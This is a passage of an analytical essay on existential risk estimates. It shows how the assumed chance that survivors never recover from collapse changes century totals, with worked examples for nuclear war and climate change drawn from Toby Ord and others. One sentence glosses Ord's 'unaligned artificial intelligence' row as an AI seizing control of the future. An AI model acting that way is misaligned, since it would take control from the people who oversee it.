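# How the assumed chance of non-recovery changes estimates of total existential risk

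## What a century risk figure contains

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Researchers often express the risk of one as a single probability for the coming century. Probably the best-known figure is 1 in 6, from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, recalled that it made headlines in 2020 and that an Australian politician had recently mentioned it in a speech. Such a figure depends on both the chance of a worldwide disaster and the chance that the survivors never recover. Authors usually publish the combined result without stating the chance of non-recovery, so readers cannot see how much the total depends on it.

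### Extinction, collapse, dystopia

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity can no longer escape: extinction, in which no humans remain; unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value.

An asteroid more than 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, is the standard example of an extinction threat, though nobody knows how likely it would be to kill everyone. Ord gave examples of the other two forms in an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books. One was a catastrophe that causes civilisation to collapse and ruins the environment so badly that the survivors' descendants remain foragers for ever. The other was a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole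 world and never loses power.

Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. The foragers might last a million years and the catastrophe would still have happened, because a species can survive indefinitely without realising its potential, as EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* notes. People often confuse the two. Stern's title refers to "human extinction", and Oman Observer's *Will we survive the next 100 years?* reports the 1 in 6 as the probability of our species dying out. Reading the figure that way leaves out dystopia and collapse, and without collapse the question of recovery doesn't arise.

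A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that people survive. An asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across would probably cause one. Each source sets its own threshold of severity. The influenza pandemic of 1918, for example, killed 3–6% of the world's population, which falls short of a threshold of 10% dead. Under the EA Forum definition, a global collapse of civilisation is a global catastrophe if it is reversible and an existential one if it is irreversible. Two identical nuclear wars could therefore be classified differently, depending on whether the survivors' descendants rebuild civilisation over the following centuries. From here on, "collapse" means the loss of industrial civilisation worldwide, with survivors.

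Not everyone accepts this vocabulary. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys four broad approaches to defining existential catastrophe, the first of which equates it with extinction. *Existential Change* criticises the best-known definitions, including Ord's, for relying on a "fuzzy undefined idea" of our potential. The criticism has some force here, because judging whether humanity has recovered requires a standard for recovery.

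### Ord's table

Table 6.1 of *The Precipice* lists Ord's estimates for the hundred years to 2120. Aird (2020) transcribed them all in a public database of existential risk estimates. "Anthropogenic" means human-made, and the percentages are rounded conversions.

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
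| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Total natural risk | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
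| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Total anthropogenic risk | 1 in 6 | 17% |
| Total existential risk | 1 in 6 | 17% |

The transcription matches the figures for individual hazards that Robert Wiblin read out to Ord in a podcast interview, published with a transcript as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Ord's *Errata* page for *The Precipice* confirms the supervolcano row. The book elsewhere overstates the frequency of the largest eruptions tenfold, but Ord derived the table's figure from the correct rate. According to the Oman Observer article, he has since said that the climate risk is lower than he thought.

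The row "Other environmental damage" includes resource depletion and biodiversity loss. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. "Unaligned artificial intelligence" mainly means an AI system that pursues goals at odds with human values and seizes control of the future. Michael Aird writes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that he could not tell whether this row also includes cases such as deliberate misuse of AI by a power-hungry group.

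Ord's figure depends on two conventions. He dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may be long before the deaths occur. If warming passes a point of no return in 2090 and civilisation collapses in 2300, the catastrophe counts towards this century's risk. His 1 in 6 also allows for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the figure would be about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring them. Much of the literature estimates risk without allowing for such efforts, so two authors may give different totals even if they agree about the hazards.

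Century risk figures also measure different outcomes. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims across 13 kinds of hazard. Some concerned extinction, some concerned civilisational collapse or a global catastrophe, and others specified no severity. Aird's database includes estimates of both extinction and collapse. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median of 19% for human extinction before 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting the century, an estimate that covers collapse but not what would follow it.

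### How far to trust the rows

Ord says the table separates his own subjective estimates from the scientific numbers in the rest of the book. He does not claim that his evidence would compel a reader to accept these estimates. In the caption, he asks readers to take only the order of magnitude seriously, since "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

A commenter on Aird's essay explained where a factor of 3 might come from. Many of the rows are round powers of ten, and on a logarithmic scale the halfway point between one power of ten and the next is a factor of √10, or about 3.16. Being right to the nearest power of ten therefore means being right to within a factor of about 3. For nuclear war, a factor of 3 in either direction gives a range from roughly 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300.

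Aird thought this far too confident. He joked that the true values might be 10 to 50 times off "if they really put their backs into it", then said seriously that even after years of research, people may still not know how many zeros such a number should have. He also pointed out that the uncertainty is uneven. Estimates of asteroid risk draw on real data, and a risk estimated at 1 in 10 could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher.

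Other published estimates support Aird here. James Fodor's *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that Ord dramatically overestimates the two largest named risks. It puts the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, 1/200 of Ord's value, though Fodor offered the number mainly to show how far they disagree. For nuclear war, Aird lists 0.005% from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong and 1% from the 2008 conference, with Ord's 0.1% in between. The conference figure covers extinction alone, so it should be the lower of the two Aird lists if the estimators otherwise agreed. A 200-fold spread makes a factor of 3 hard to defend as a measure of what is known, though it does not prove that Ord's own band is too narrow, because the other estimates may simply be worse than his.

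### One hazard, three terms

To see what a row contains, it helps to write it as a formula. The notation is not Ord's. For a single hazard,

r = e + c × q

where

- r is the existential risk from the hazard over the century, the number that appears in a table like Ord's;
- e is the direct extinction probability, the chance that the hazard kills everyone without a period of collapse in between;
- c is the collapse probability, the chance that the hazard causes a collapse that leaves survivors;
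- q is the non-recovery probability, the chance that humanity never recovers, given that the collapse has happened.

The formula multiplies c by q because the catastrophe requires both steps. Beard and colleagues describe this as a general method for unprecedented events, which breaks an event into a chain of steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. The formula then adds e because the two routes exclude each other, since a hazard that kills everybody at once leaves no survivors who could fail to recover. If the survivors of a collapse die out two centuries later, that extinction counts under q. The formula has no separate term for dystopia, so it suits nuclear war or an asteroid much better than a hazard that takes control of people and leaves them alive.

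A hypothetical hazard has a 0.1% chance per century of killing everyone outright and a 4% chance of causing a collapse (c). If survivors fail to recover in one case out of ten (q), then c × q is 4% × 10% = 0.4%, and the total risk r is 0.1% + 0.4% = 0.5%, or 1 in 200. If the other two figures stay fixed, r rises or falls with q.

| Non-recovery probability (q) | Collapse part (c × q) | Existential risk (r) |
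|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 4% | 4.1% |

The hazard and its frequency are the same in every row, but its existential risk varies by a factor of 41 only because the rows assume different chances of non-recovery. The size of q's effect on r depends on c. If a hazard would either kill everyone or do little lasting damage, changing q would hardly change r.

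Readers also can't work out the separate chances of collapse and non-recovery from a single published figure. An author who reports 0.4% for this hazard might believe in a 4% chance of collapse and a 10% chance of non-recovery, or in a 0.8% chance of collapse and a 50% chance of non-recovery. Pamlin and Armstrong define an "infinite impact" as either the end of all human life or a collapse without recovery, so their definition combines the two outcomes.

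Splitting a risk figure into steps makes its assumptions visible, but those assumptions can still be wrong. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that research on enhanced influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple chain of events, a laboratory infection followed by a biosecurity failure, yet they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

### From hazards to a century total

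Humanity gets through the century intact only if it avoids every one of the catastrophes. If the hazards are independent, the chance of that is the product of the chances of avoiding each, and the century total is

R = 1 − Π(1 − r)

where Π means "multiply together for all hazards". When the risks are small this is almost the plain sum. Two hazards at 0.1% each give 0.1999%, against a sum of 0.2%.

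Ord's rows add up to 19.0%, while the formula gives 17.8%, or about 1 in 5.6, which is close to his rounded 1 in 6. Ord did not do this arithmetic himself. Most of the gap comes from AI, the only row large enough for overlap with the others to matter. The formula assumes that the risks are independent. If the same circumstances tended to cause several of these catastrophes together, the total would be lower for the same rows, though never below the largest single row, 10%. If no two of them could happen in the same century, the total would be 19%. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a programme for practising criticism, is sceptical of Ord's individual probabilities but calls his treatment of how risks combine "very solid".

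### Why non-recovery is the hardest term to observe

Some of the other inputs can be estimated at least partly from counts. Astronomers estimate that there are about 920 near-Earth asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across, and that they have found about 95% of them. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of one of the largest asteroids hitting Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century, and at most a hundredth of that in the next one, because none of the known objects is on course to hit. The frequency of impacts is not in much doubt, though their effect on people is less certain.

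Humanity's survival so far is also evidence about the risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has been around for roughly 2,000 centuries. At a natural extinction risk of 1% per century, the odds of lasting that long would be about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far smaller. As Aird's essay notes, this argument applies much less neatly to unrecoverable collapse than to extinction. For nearly all of those 2,000 centuries, there was no industrial civilisation that could have collapsed.

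No global industrial collapse has ever happened. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and the diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas may have killed as much as 90% of the local population. Both happened before industrialization, and neither brought down societies everywhere at once, so there are no past trials from which to estimate q. Ord suggested to Fitch that one might need a thousand opportunities to establish a probability of one per cent from experience.

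Even a real collapse would provide little evidence about q. A recovery would be a single trial under the conditions of that particular disaster. A failure to recover would be even harder to interpret, because a society that had gone five centuries without industry could still recover in the sixth. So nobody who puts q at 1% or at 50% will find out whether they were wrong. Any value is a judgement about what survivors would have left to work with. In the podcast interview, Ord split his 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war into the chance of a full-scale war and the chance that such a war would end human potential. The second number is related to q but broader, since it also covers direct extinction and the chance of a collapse.

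## Splitting a published figure: nuclear war

In the 2020 podcast interview and a 2024 EA Forum comment, Ord gave enough detail about nuclear war for readers to split his 1 in 1,000 estimate into the terms of r = e + c × q.

In the 2024 comment, Ord replied to a reader who thought that *The Precipice* defines existential risk broadly but then estimates hazards such as nuclear war almost entirely by their chance of killing everyone at once. Ord said that for many risks, including nuclear war and supervolcanic eruptions, he had assumed that direct extinction and collapse contributed about equally. He assumed that collapse was something like ten times as likely as direct extinction, but had a 90% chance of being followed by recovery. Including collapse had therefore roughly doubled several of his estimates. He had left out the ways nuclear tension could make other catastrophes more likely.

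### From one number to three

The comment supplies a ratio and a chance of recovery, and Ord's table supplies the total. The arithmetic from here on is not Ord's.

1. A 90% chance of recovery means that q = 0.1.
2. Collapse is ten times as likely as direct extinction, so c = 10e.
3. Substituting both into the formula gives r = e + (10e × 0.1) = 2e.
4. Since r = 0.001, e = 0.0005 and c = 0.005.

Ord's figure therefore implies a 1 in 2,000 chance that nuclear war kills everyone directly this century and a 1 in 200 chance that it causes a collapse with survivors. With e and c fixed, the existential risk from nuclear war depends on q as follows.

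| Non-recovery probability (q) | Direct extinction (e) | Collapse part (c × q) | Existential risk (r) | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0% | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.055% | about 1 in 1,800 |
| 0.1 (Ord) | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.2% | 1 in 500 |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.3% | about 1 in 330 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.55% | about 1 in 180 |

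Assuming that survivors would certainly rebuild only halves Ord's figure, because the chance of direct extinction remains, while assuming that they certainly would not multiplies it by 5.5. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others put the chance of non-recovery at 90%. These views give total risks from nuclear war of about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200, respectively. Ord's margin of error, a factor of 3 either way, covers the results for any chance of non-recovery up to 50%.

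His "something like" ten times is approximate, but changing the ratio affects the result only moderately. If collapse were only five times as likely as direct extinction, with the total still 1 in 1,000 at q = 0.1, raising q to 0.5 would increase the total to about 1 in 430. If collapse were twenty times as likely, the same change would increase it to about 1 in 270. The table's figure of 1 in 330 is between the two.

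The same ratios, applied to Ord's supervolcano estimate of 1 in 10,000, give a 1 in 20,000 chance of direct extinction and a 1 in 2,000 chance of collapse. The total again varies by a factor of 11 as q goes from 0 to 1.

### What Ord said about the war itself

In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord broke down the 1 in 1,000 differently. He put the likelihood of full-scale nuclear war over the coming hundred years at 5%, and the likelihood of such a war ending human potential at 2%. If full-scale wars account for all of the risk, dividing e and c by 5% gives a 1% chance of direct extinction and a 10% chance of collapse once a war has begun. A tenth of those collapses would be permanent, which adds another 1% and brings the total to his 2%. This calculation shows what the split assumes about a war, but it doesn't check the split independently, since any split of 1 in 1,000 would also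 total 2% when divided by 5%.

Those assumptions look high compared with the rest of what Ord said. The main known way for a nuclear war to kill people far from the targets is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Ord said the researchers now working on it do not claim that it could cause extinction and, when asked, can't really see how it would. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who studied it in the 1980s, thought it could. New Zealand and south-eastern Australia have coasts and fisheries and are unlikely to be major targets. Ord could not see why New Zealand would even lose its industry, although it might run short of imported microprocessors.

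Most of his 2% therefore came from things nobody has modelled. Scientists first suggested nuclear winter 38 years into the nuclear era, so they may have missed other effects of the same size. A future arms race could also produce ten or a hundred times as many weapons, enough to make radioactive fallout an extinction threat. These worries are reasonable, but they are little help in judging whether the chance of extinction in a full-scale war is 1% or 0.01%.

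It is also unclear what Ord meant by "collapse". In the interview, he used it for the loss of all civilisation, a return to the way people lived 15,000 years ago, and found it very hard to see how nuclear war could go that far. A 10% chance of such a collapse after a full-scale war seems inconsistent with that remark. His 2024 comment doesn't define the term, so he may have meant something milder. Wiblin pointed out that the chance of recovery also depends on which level of collapse is meant, since civilisation has arisen independently several times but there has been only one industrial revolution. Ord accepted that he might be analysing the wrong level, and that a milder collapse could account for more of the risk because it is so much more likely.

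So c = 0.005 and q = 0.1 should be used as a pair. Collapse here means the loss of industrial civilisation, and applying these values to it assumes that Ord's ratio also holds for that kind of loss. If he meant the loss of all civilisation, the chance of losing industrial civilisation must be at least 0.5% and could be several times higher.

In a talk in early 2024 on how the risks had changed since the book, Ord said he had not rated nuclear war higher partly because, with current arsenals, there was no known scientific pathway to extinction and no solid account of how a war could permanently end civilisation. He thought the risk had since gone up, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction,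 had also left the field.

He gave no new number, but his reasons apply to particular terms. Greater tension makes a war more likely, and larger arsenals make a given war more destructive. Both raise e and c, and neither changes q very directly. If the chance of a full-scale war doubled from 5% to 10% and nothing else changed, the existential risk would double to 1 in 500. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.3 while keeping the chance of war at 5% would give the same result.

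### The same exercise with 80,000 Hours

The current version of *Nuclear weapons*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20–50%. It gives a range of 0.005–1% for published estimates of the existential risk and adopts a figure of about 0.01%, a tenth of Ord's.

An earlier version, which people still quote, put the direct existential risk below 0.01% and the indirect risk at around ten times as much. The current version drops that ratio, and its author now guesses that indirect effects are no more likely than direct ones to lead to an existential catastrophe. Applying the old ratio to the new total of 0.01% would combine two incompatible views.

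To compare the versions with Ord, the table below treats each "less than" and "no more than" as an equality, so the values are rough upper or lower limits. It also treats all indirect risk as collapse without recovery. Neither version states a value for q, so the table assumes that 80,000 Hours had Ord's value of 0.1 in mind.

| | Ord | 80,000 Hours, earlier | 80,000 Hours, current |
|---|---|---|---|
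| Direct extinction (e) | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| Collapse (c), if q = 0.1 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Existential risk at q = 0 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| Existential risk at q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| Existential risk at q = 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.51% | 0.03% |
| Existential risk at q = 1 | 0.55% | 1.01% | 0.055% |

Ord's estimate and the earlier profile have almost the same total, but the earlier profile is much more sensitive to q. Between the two extremes of q, Ord's total rises 11-fold and the earlier profile's rises about 100-fold, because nearly all of the earlier profile's total came from indirect effects. The current profile has the same proportions as Ord's estimate but is a tenth of the size.

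Treating indirect risk as collapse is the weakest step here. 80,000 Hours also counts other knock-on effects, such as worse political values becoming permanent or a damaged society being more exposed to a pandemic. Some of these could happen without a collapse, and changing q would not affect them.

Many of the published estimates that 80,000 Hours collects have a similar problem because they cover only extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, for instance, participants estimated the chance that nuclear war would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The median was 0.07% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasting) and 0.55% among specialists. Such figures are much closer to e than to r because they leave out a world in which scattered survivors never rebuild. Applying q therefore requires a separate estimate of collapse. The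 superforecasters' median is close to the 0.05% derived from Ord.

### Which nuclear war?

q should be multiplied by the chance of collapse, not the chance of nuclear war, although estimates of the chance of war are easier to find. Multiplying the 35% midpoint of 80,000 Hours' range for nuclear war by Ord's 10% chance of non-recovery gives 3.5%, or about 1 in 29. That is 35 times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war and 350 times the estimate 80,000 Hours adopts.

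The calculation is wrong because the 35% covers a nuclear conflict of any size, while the 10% applies only after civilisation has collapsed. Multiplying them assumes that every nuclear war, even one that ends after two detonations, destroys industrial civilisation worldwide.

Some of the estimates that 80,000 Hours lists use very low death thresholds. Superforecasters gave a 33% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2100. Participants in the 2008 conference on catastrophic risk gave a roughly 26% chance that a nuclear war would kill at least a million. Even a million deaths would be about one person in 8,000 worldwide.

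The correction is to split c into two factors:

r = e + w × k × q

where w is the chance of a nuclear war per century and k is the chance that such a war causes a collapse with survivors. Both must refer to the same kind of war. The next table shows four starting points that all lead to the c of 0.5% derived from Ord. The values of k are back-calculated to reach that result, so they are no evidence for it.

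| Starting event | Chance per century (w) | Chance that it causes collapse (k) | Collapse probability (c) | Correct c × q, at q = 0.1 | Mistaken w × q, at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war of any size (80,000 Hours, midpoint) | 35% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 3.5% |
| Nuclear war killing over 10% of people (80,000 Hours) | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war (Ord) | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
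| Collapse itself | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The mistaken method gives a smaller answer when the starting event is worse, and its answer is correct only when that event is collapse itself. With the full formula, a 35% chance of war gives 0.05% + (35% × 1.4% × 10%), which rounds to Ord's 0.1%.

The second row uses 80,000 Hours' best guess of a 1 in 10 chance that a nuclear catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, a period slightly shorter than a century. Such a catastrophe would kill more people than any event in recorded history, but most of the world's industry might survive it.

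People can also make the mistake in the other direction by treating Ord's 2% as q. The 2% is the chance that a full-scale war ends human potential, so it already includes the chance of collapse. Multiplying it by the 0.5% chance of collapse would give 0.01%, a fifth of the correct collapse part.

Forecasts of the size of a war give some idea of how far apart the first and third rows should be. In February 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that if a nuclear detonation killed someone before 2050, there would be a 39% chance of more than 100 offensive detonations by then and an 11% chance of more than 1,000. Multiplying that 11% by a 35% chance of war gives about a 4% chance of a very large war, close to Ord's 5%.

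The chance of collapse after a large war is much harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours describes a dispute over one scenario, in which India and Pakistan exchange 100 small warheads. Alan Robock and Brian Toon's group finds 1–2°C of cooling for 3 to 10 years, while researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory find 0–0.5°C. Modellers who disagree this much about temperature can't settle how harvests would respond, let alone whether industry would survive.

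### How small could direct extinction be?

The 0.05% value for e was derived algebraically, and several people who have looked at the mechanisms think it is far too high. 80,000 Hours uses a rough calculation to rule out the possibility that the explosions alone would kill everyone. An 800-kiloton warhead kills nearly everyone within 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. The world has about 3.5 million square kilometres of urban land, so destroying all of it would take around 175,000 such warheads. The nuclear powers own about 12,000 warheads of all sizes, and only 55% of people live in urban areas.

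Nuclear winter is the more serious candidate. Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on a 2007 study of it, estimated the chance that nobody would survive a scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. 80,000 Hours quotes his estimate as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The split of Ord's figure implied 1 in 100 for a full-scale war. Part of the gap is justified, because Ord was allowing for larger future arsenals and unknown effects, while Oman was judging one specified scenario. Even so, most of Ord's e must come from outside the known science.

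In 2024, Vasco Grilo, a frequent contributor to the EA Forum, estimated the annual chance of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 170 billion, for a typical year between 2025 and 2050. Ord's split implies an annual chance of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is about 843,000 times larger.

Grilo combined two estimates. One came from the record of past wars. He took deaths in conflict each year from 1400 to 2000 as a share of world population, fitted 111 statistical models to the data and extrapolated to the death of everyone. This gave 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. The other followed a chain of steps for nuclear war in particular:

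- a 1.31% annual chance that a nuclear weapon detonates as an act of war, from a Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050;
- a 4.22% chance that the world then produces too little food, from a simulation of how many weapons go off, how many hit cities and how much soot rises;
- a one in a million chance that humanity dies out if food is that short.

The product is 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. His final number is the geometric mean of the two estimates, the square root of their product.

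The last step in the calculation lowers the result most and has the least support. Grilo based the one-in-a-million figure on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A critic objected that this is the average risk for a species in ordinary conditions, whereas the calculation needs the risk for a starving species. Using the same number with and without a famine would imply that famine adds no risk. Grilo answered that humans are much safer than other mammals in normal times, and that a severe food shortage would put them in the position of an average species. His answer is coherent, but it is an analogy, and he offered no measurement to support it.

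Other commenters argued that nobody understands the effects of a nuclear war on society well enough to justify a final estimate of 1 in 170 billion. Once the modelled risk is this low, nearly all of the real risk lies in the chance that the model is wrong. One commenter gave the example of a program written to print random digits whose first 200 outputs are all zeros. If the program works as intended, the probability of this is 10⁻²⁰⁰, and a bug in the code is far more likely than that. The same commenter pointed out that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the risk exceeds 0.001% must estimate the overall risk to be at least 0.0001%, however small the risk is otherwise.

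Grilo replied that the one-in-a-million figure was meant to cover unknown causes, and that without it his answer would have been many orders of magnitude lower. For the superforecasters to be right, his model would have to be missing 99.9998% of the risk, which he found hard to believe. He also argued that a risk that is hard to model is more uncertain but not necessarily higher, and that a model whose predictions conflict with the history of war deserves little weight.

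The critics have the stronger case. The superforecasters' median is equivalent to 3.57 × 10⁻⁶ a year up to 2050. Giving their view a weight of 1%, and assuming zero risk otherwise, yields about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year, some 6,000 times Grilo's figure. Staying near his figure would require giving them a weight of less than about 1 in 600,000. His averaging method also matters, because the ordinary mean of his two estimates is 47 times their geometric mean. None of this supports Ord's 0.05%, however. Grilo's work and Oman's remark both suggest that the known mechanisms contribute very little, and a value of e well below Ord's but above Grilo's is easy to defend.

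Grilo also discounted e because, he argued, another intelligent species would probably evolve if humans died out, during the billion years or so that Earth remains habitable. On his assumptions, the chance that none would evolve is only 0.05%. Under the definition used here, human extinction counts in full because the potential in question is humanity's.

### Ord's figure without direct extinction

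If e is effectively zero and c stays at 0.5%, the formula becomes r = 0.005 × q. At Ord's q of 0.1, the existential risk from nuclear war is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is half his published figure. At q = 0.01 it is 1 in 20,000, and at q = 0.5 it is 1 in 400.

A lower e does not have to mean a lower c. Grilo argued that if direct risk is astronomically low and indirect risk is ten times as high, as the old 80,000 Hours profile had it, then indirect risk is astronomically low too. Applied to Ord's ratio, the same reasoning would reduce the whole figure to almost nothing. But "ten times as likely" summarised two guesses and does not require one to fall with the other. People who lower e usually do so because they expect some communities to survive somewhere, and their survival does not protect industry elsewhere. If anything, cases that used to count as extinction become cases of collapse.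 Moving all of Ord's e into c would raise c from 0.5% to 0.55%, and the total at q = 0.1 would be 0.055%, or about 1 in 1,800.

A direct argument for a lower c carries more weight. Grilo concluded that a global collapse was very unlikely, citing an estimate that the largest area any country could destroy in a first strike is about 65,000 square kilometres, or about 3.4% of the world's urban land. However, lost trade could do damage well beyond the blast zones. One study found that New Zealand could grow enough food in a nuclear winter, but a commenter on the 80,000 Hours profile noted that the country imports all its refined fuel and would have much smaller harvests without diesel and imported fertiliser. A reader persuaded by Grilo might cut c tenfold to 0.05%, which at q = 0.1 leaves a risk of 1 in 20,000.

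Removing e also makes the result far more sensitive to the assumed chance of recovery. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.5 multiplies the risk by about 5.5 with Ord's value of e, but by 50 when e is zero.

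## Splitting a figure with no single event: climate change

Ord's estimate for climate change is also 1 in 1,000, but it is harder to split than his estimate for nuclear war. Warming builds up over decades, so there is no agreed event, like the outbreak of a war, for c to refer to. Ord does not appear to have published a split for climate change either. His 2024 comment named nuclear war and supervolcanic eruptions, but not climate change. The splits below are therefore illustrations, and the arithmetic is not Ord's.

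### What c could refer to

One candidate is warming beyond some threshold, which has published probabilities. Halstead (2023), in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, estimated that the policies in force in 2022 would most likely lead to about 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. He put the chance of 4°C at around 5% and the chance of 6°C at well below 1%. Multiplying the 5% by a 10% chance of non-recovery gives 0.5%, five times Ord's whole estimate for climate change. This repeats the mistake of applying q to a nuclear war of any size, because 4°C of warming need not cause a collapse. In the economic models that Halstead trusts most, the damage from 4°C is around 5% of world GDP.

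So c has to refer to collapse itself, and its value then depends on which collapses count towards this century. On Halstead's figures, the sea will probably rise by 75 centimetres this century and by 10 metres over 10,000 years. Under Ord's convention, a collapse in 2300 counts towards this century if humanity loses its potential before 2120. An author who counted only collapses before 2100 would report a smaller c, even if they agreed with Ord about everything else.

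The distinction between e and c × q is also less clear. Heat and failed harvests would probably kill people over decades or centuries, and industry would almost certainly fail long before the last survivors died. In the formula, this sequence is a collapse followed by non-recovery, although many writers would call it direct extinction from climate change. Only very fast climate change could add much to e.

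### How Ord reached 1 in 1,000

Ord began with the most extreme possibilities. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had hoped to dismiss the runaway greenhouse effect. In this scenario, evaporating oceans add water vapour to the air, which traps more heat until the oceans are gone and the temperature has risen by hundreds of degrees. A paper in *Nature* had concluded that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause this without a brighter Sun. Ord thought that was probably right but didn't want to rely entirely on one paper. A "moist greenhouse" would stop earlier, at perhaps 40°C of warming, and scientists were less sure they could rule it out. Even then, he could imagine some people surviving in refrigerated settlements or in Antarctica.

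Ord found the distant past less reassuring than he had expected. The Earth has been much hotter than it is now and kept its oceans, but in some of those periods the land formed a single supercontinent, and today's rate of warming may be unprecedented. He also worried about the carbon in permafrost and in methane clathrates, an ice-like substance on the sea floor. Each store holds far more carbon than humans have emitted. Scientists expect any large release to take many centuries, but Ord found no argument that put a firm limit on it.

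Apart from these cases, he knew of no effect that could plausibly cause extinction or an irrevocable collapse. At 10°C of warming, parts of the world would become too hot for people to live outdoors, but coasts and high plateaus such as Tibet would fare better. He had looked at models of up to about 20°C and still found substantial habitable areas.

Wiblin asked whether a much smaller population could support enough researchers and factories to keep technology advancing, or a world limited to a billion people would get stuck. Ord replied that the world had already reached a fair level of development when it had a billion people, and that survivors would also have more time and would still understand many later technologies. He accepted that the concern would apply to a small enough population. This is the closest he came to discussing q for climate change, and it suggests he thought q was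 low.

His 1 in 1,000 comes mainly from doubt about the models. Climate change on this scale could have an effect that scientists have missed, as they missed nuclear winter for decades. That is a fair reason for not putting the risk at zero, but it doesn't help split the figure, because nobody can say how many people would survive an effect whose mechanism is unknown.

### Two splits of the same number

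Both splits below give 1 in 1,000 when q is 0.1, the value Ord used for nuclear war.

| | Mostly direct extinction | Mostly unrecovered collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Direct extinction (e) | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Collapse (c) | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Existential risk at q = 0.01 | 0.091% (about 1 in 1,100) | 0.019% (about 1 in 5,300) |
| Existential risk at q = 0.1 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| Existential risk at q = 0.5 | 0.14% (about 1 in 710) | 0.46% (about 1 in 220) |

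Raising q from 0.01 to 0.5 multiplies the risk by about 1.5 in the first split and by 24 in the second. The first split's estimate stays within Ord's factor-of-3 margin across this range, while the second's falls outside it at both ends.

The second split suits a slow hazard better, and Ord's remarks about habitable refuges also make a large e hard to defend. But this split requires a 0.9% chance that warming destroys industry worldwide, which is high given Halstead's probabilities. Warming of 6°C or more is too unlikely to account for all of that 0.9%, even if such warming always caused a collapse. If the 0.9% came from all cases of 4°C or more, about 18% of them would have to end in collapse. The requirement was easier to meet when the chance of 6°C seemed to be above 10%, because a collapse in fewer than 9% of those cases would have been enough.

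The result also depends on the starting value of q. If Ord had 0.3 in mind for climate change, c would need to be only 0.3% in the collapse part of the second split. The total would then rise 12-fold instead of 24-fold, from 0.013% at q = 0.01 to 0.16% at q = 0.5.

### Recovering in a hotter world

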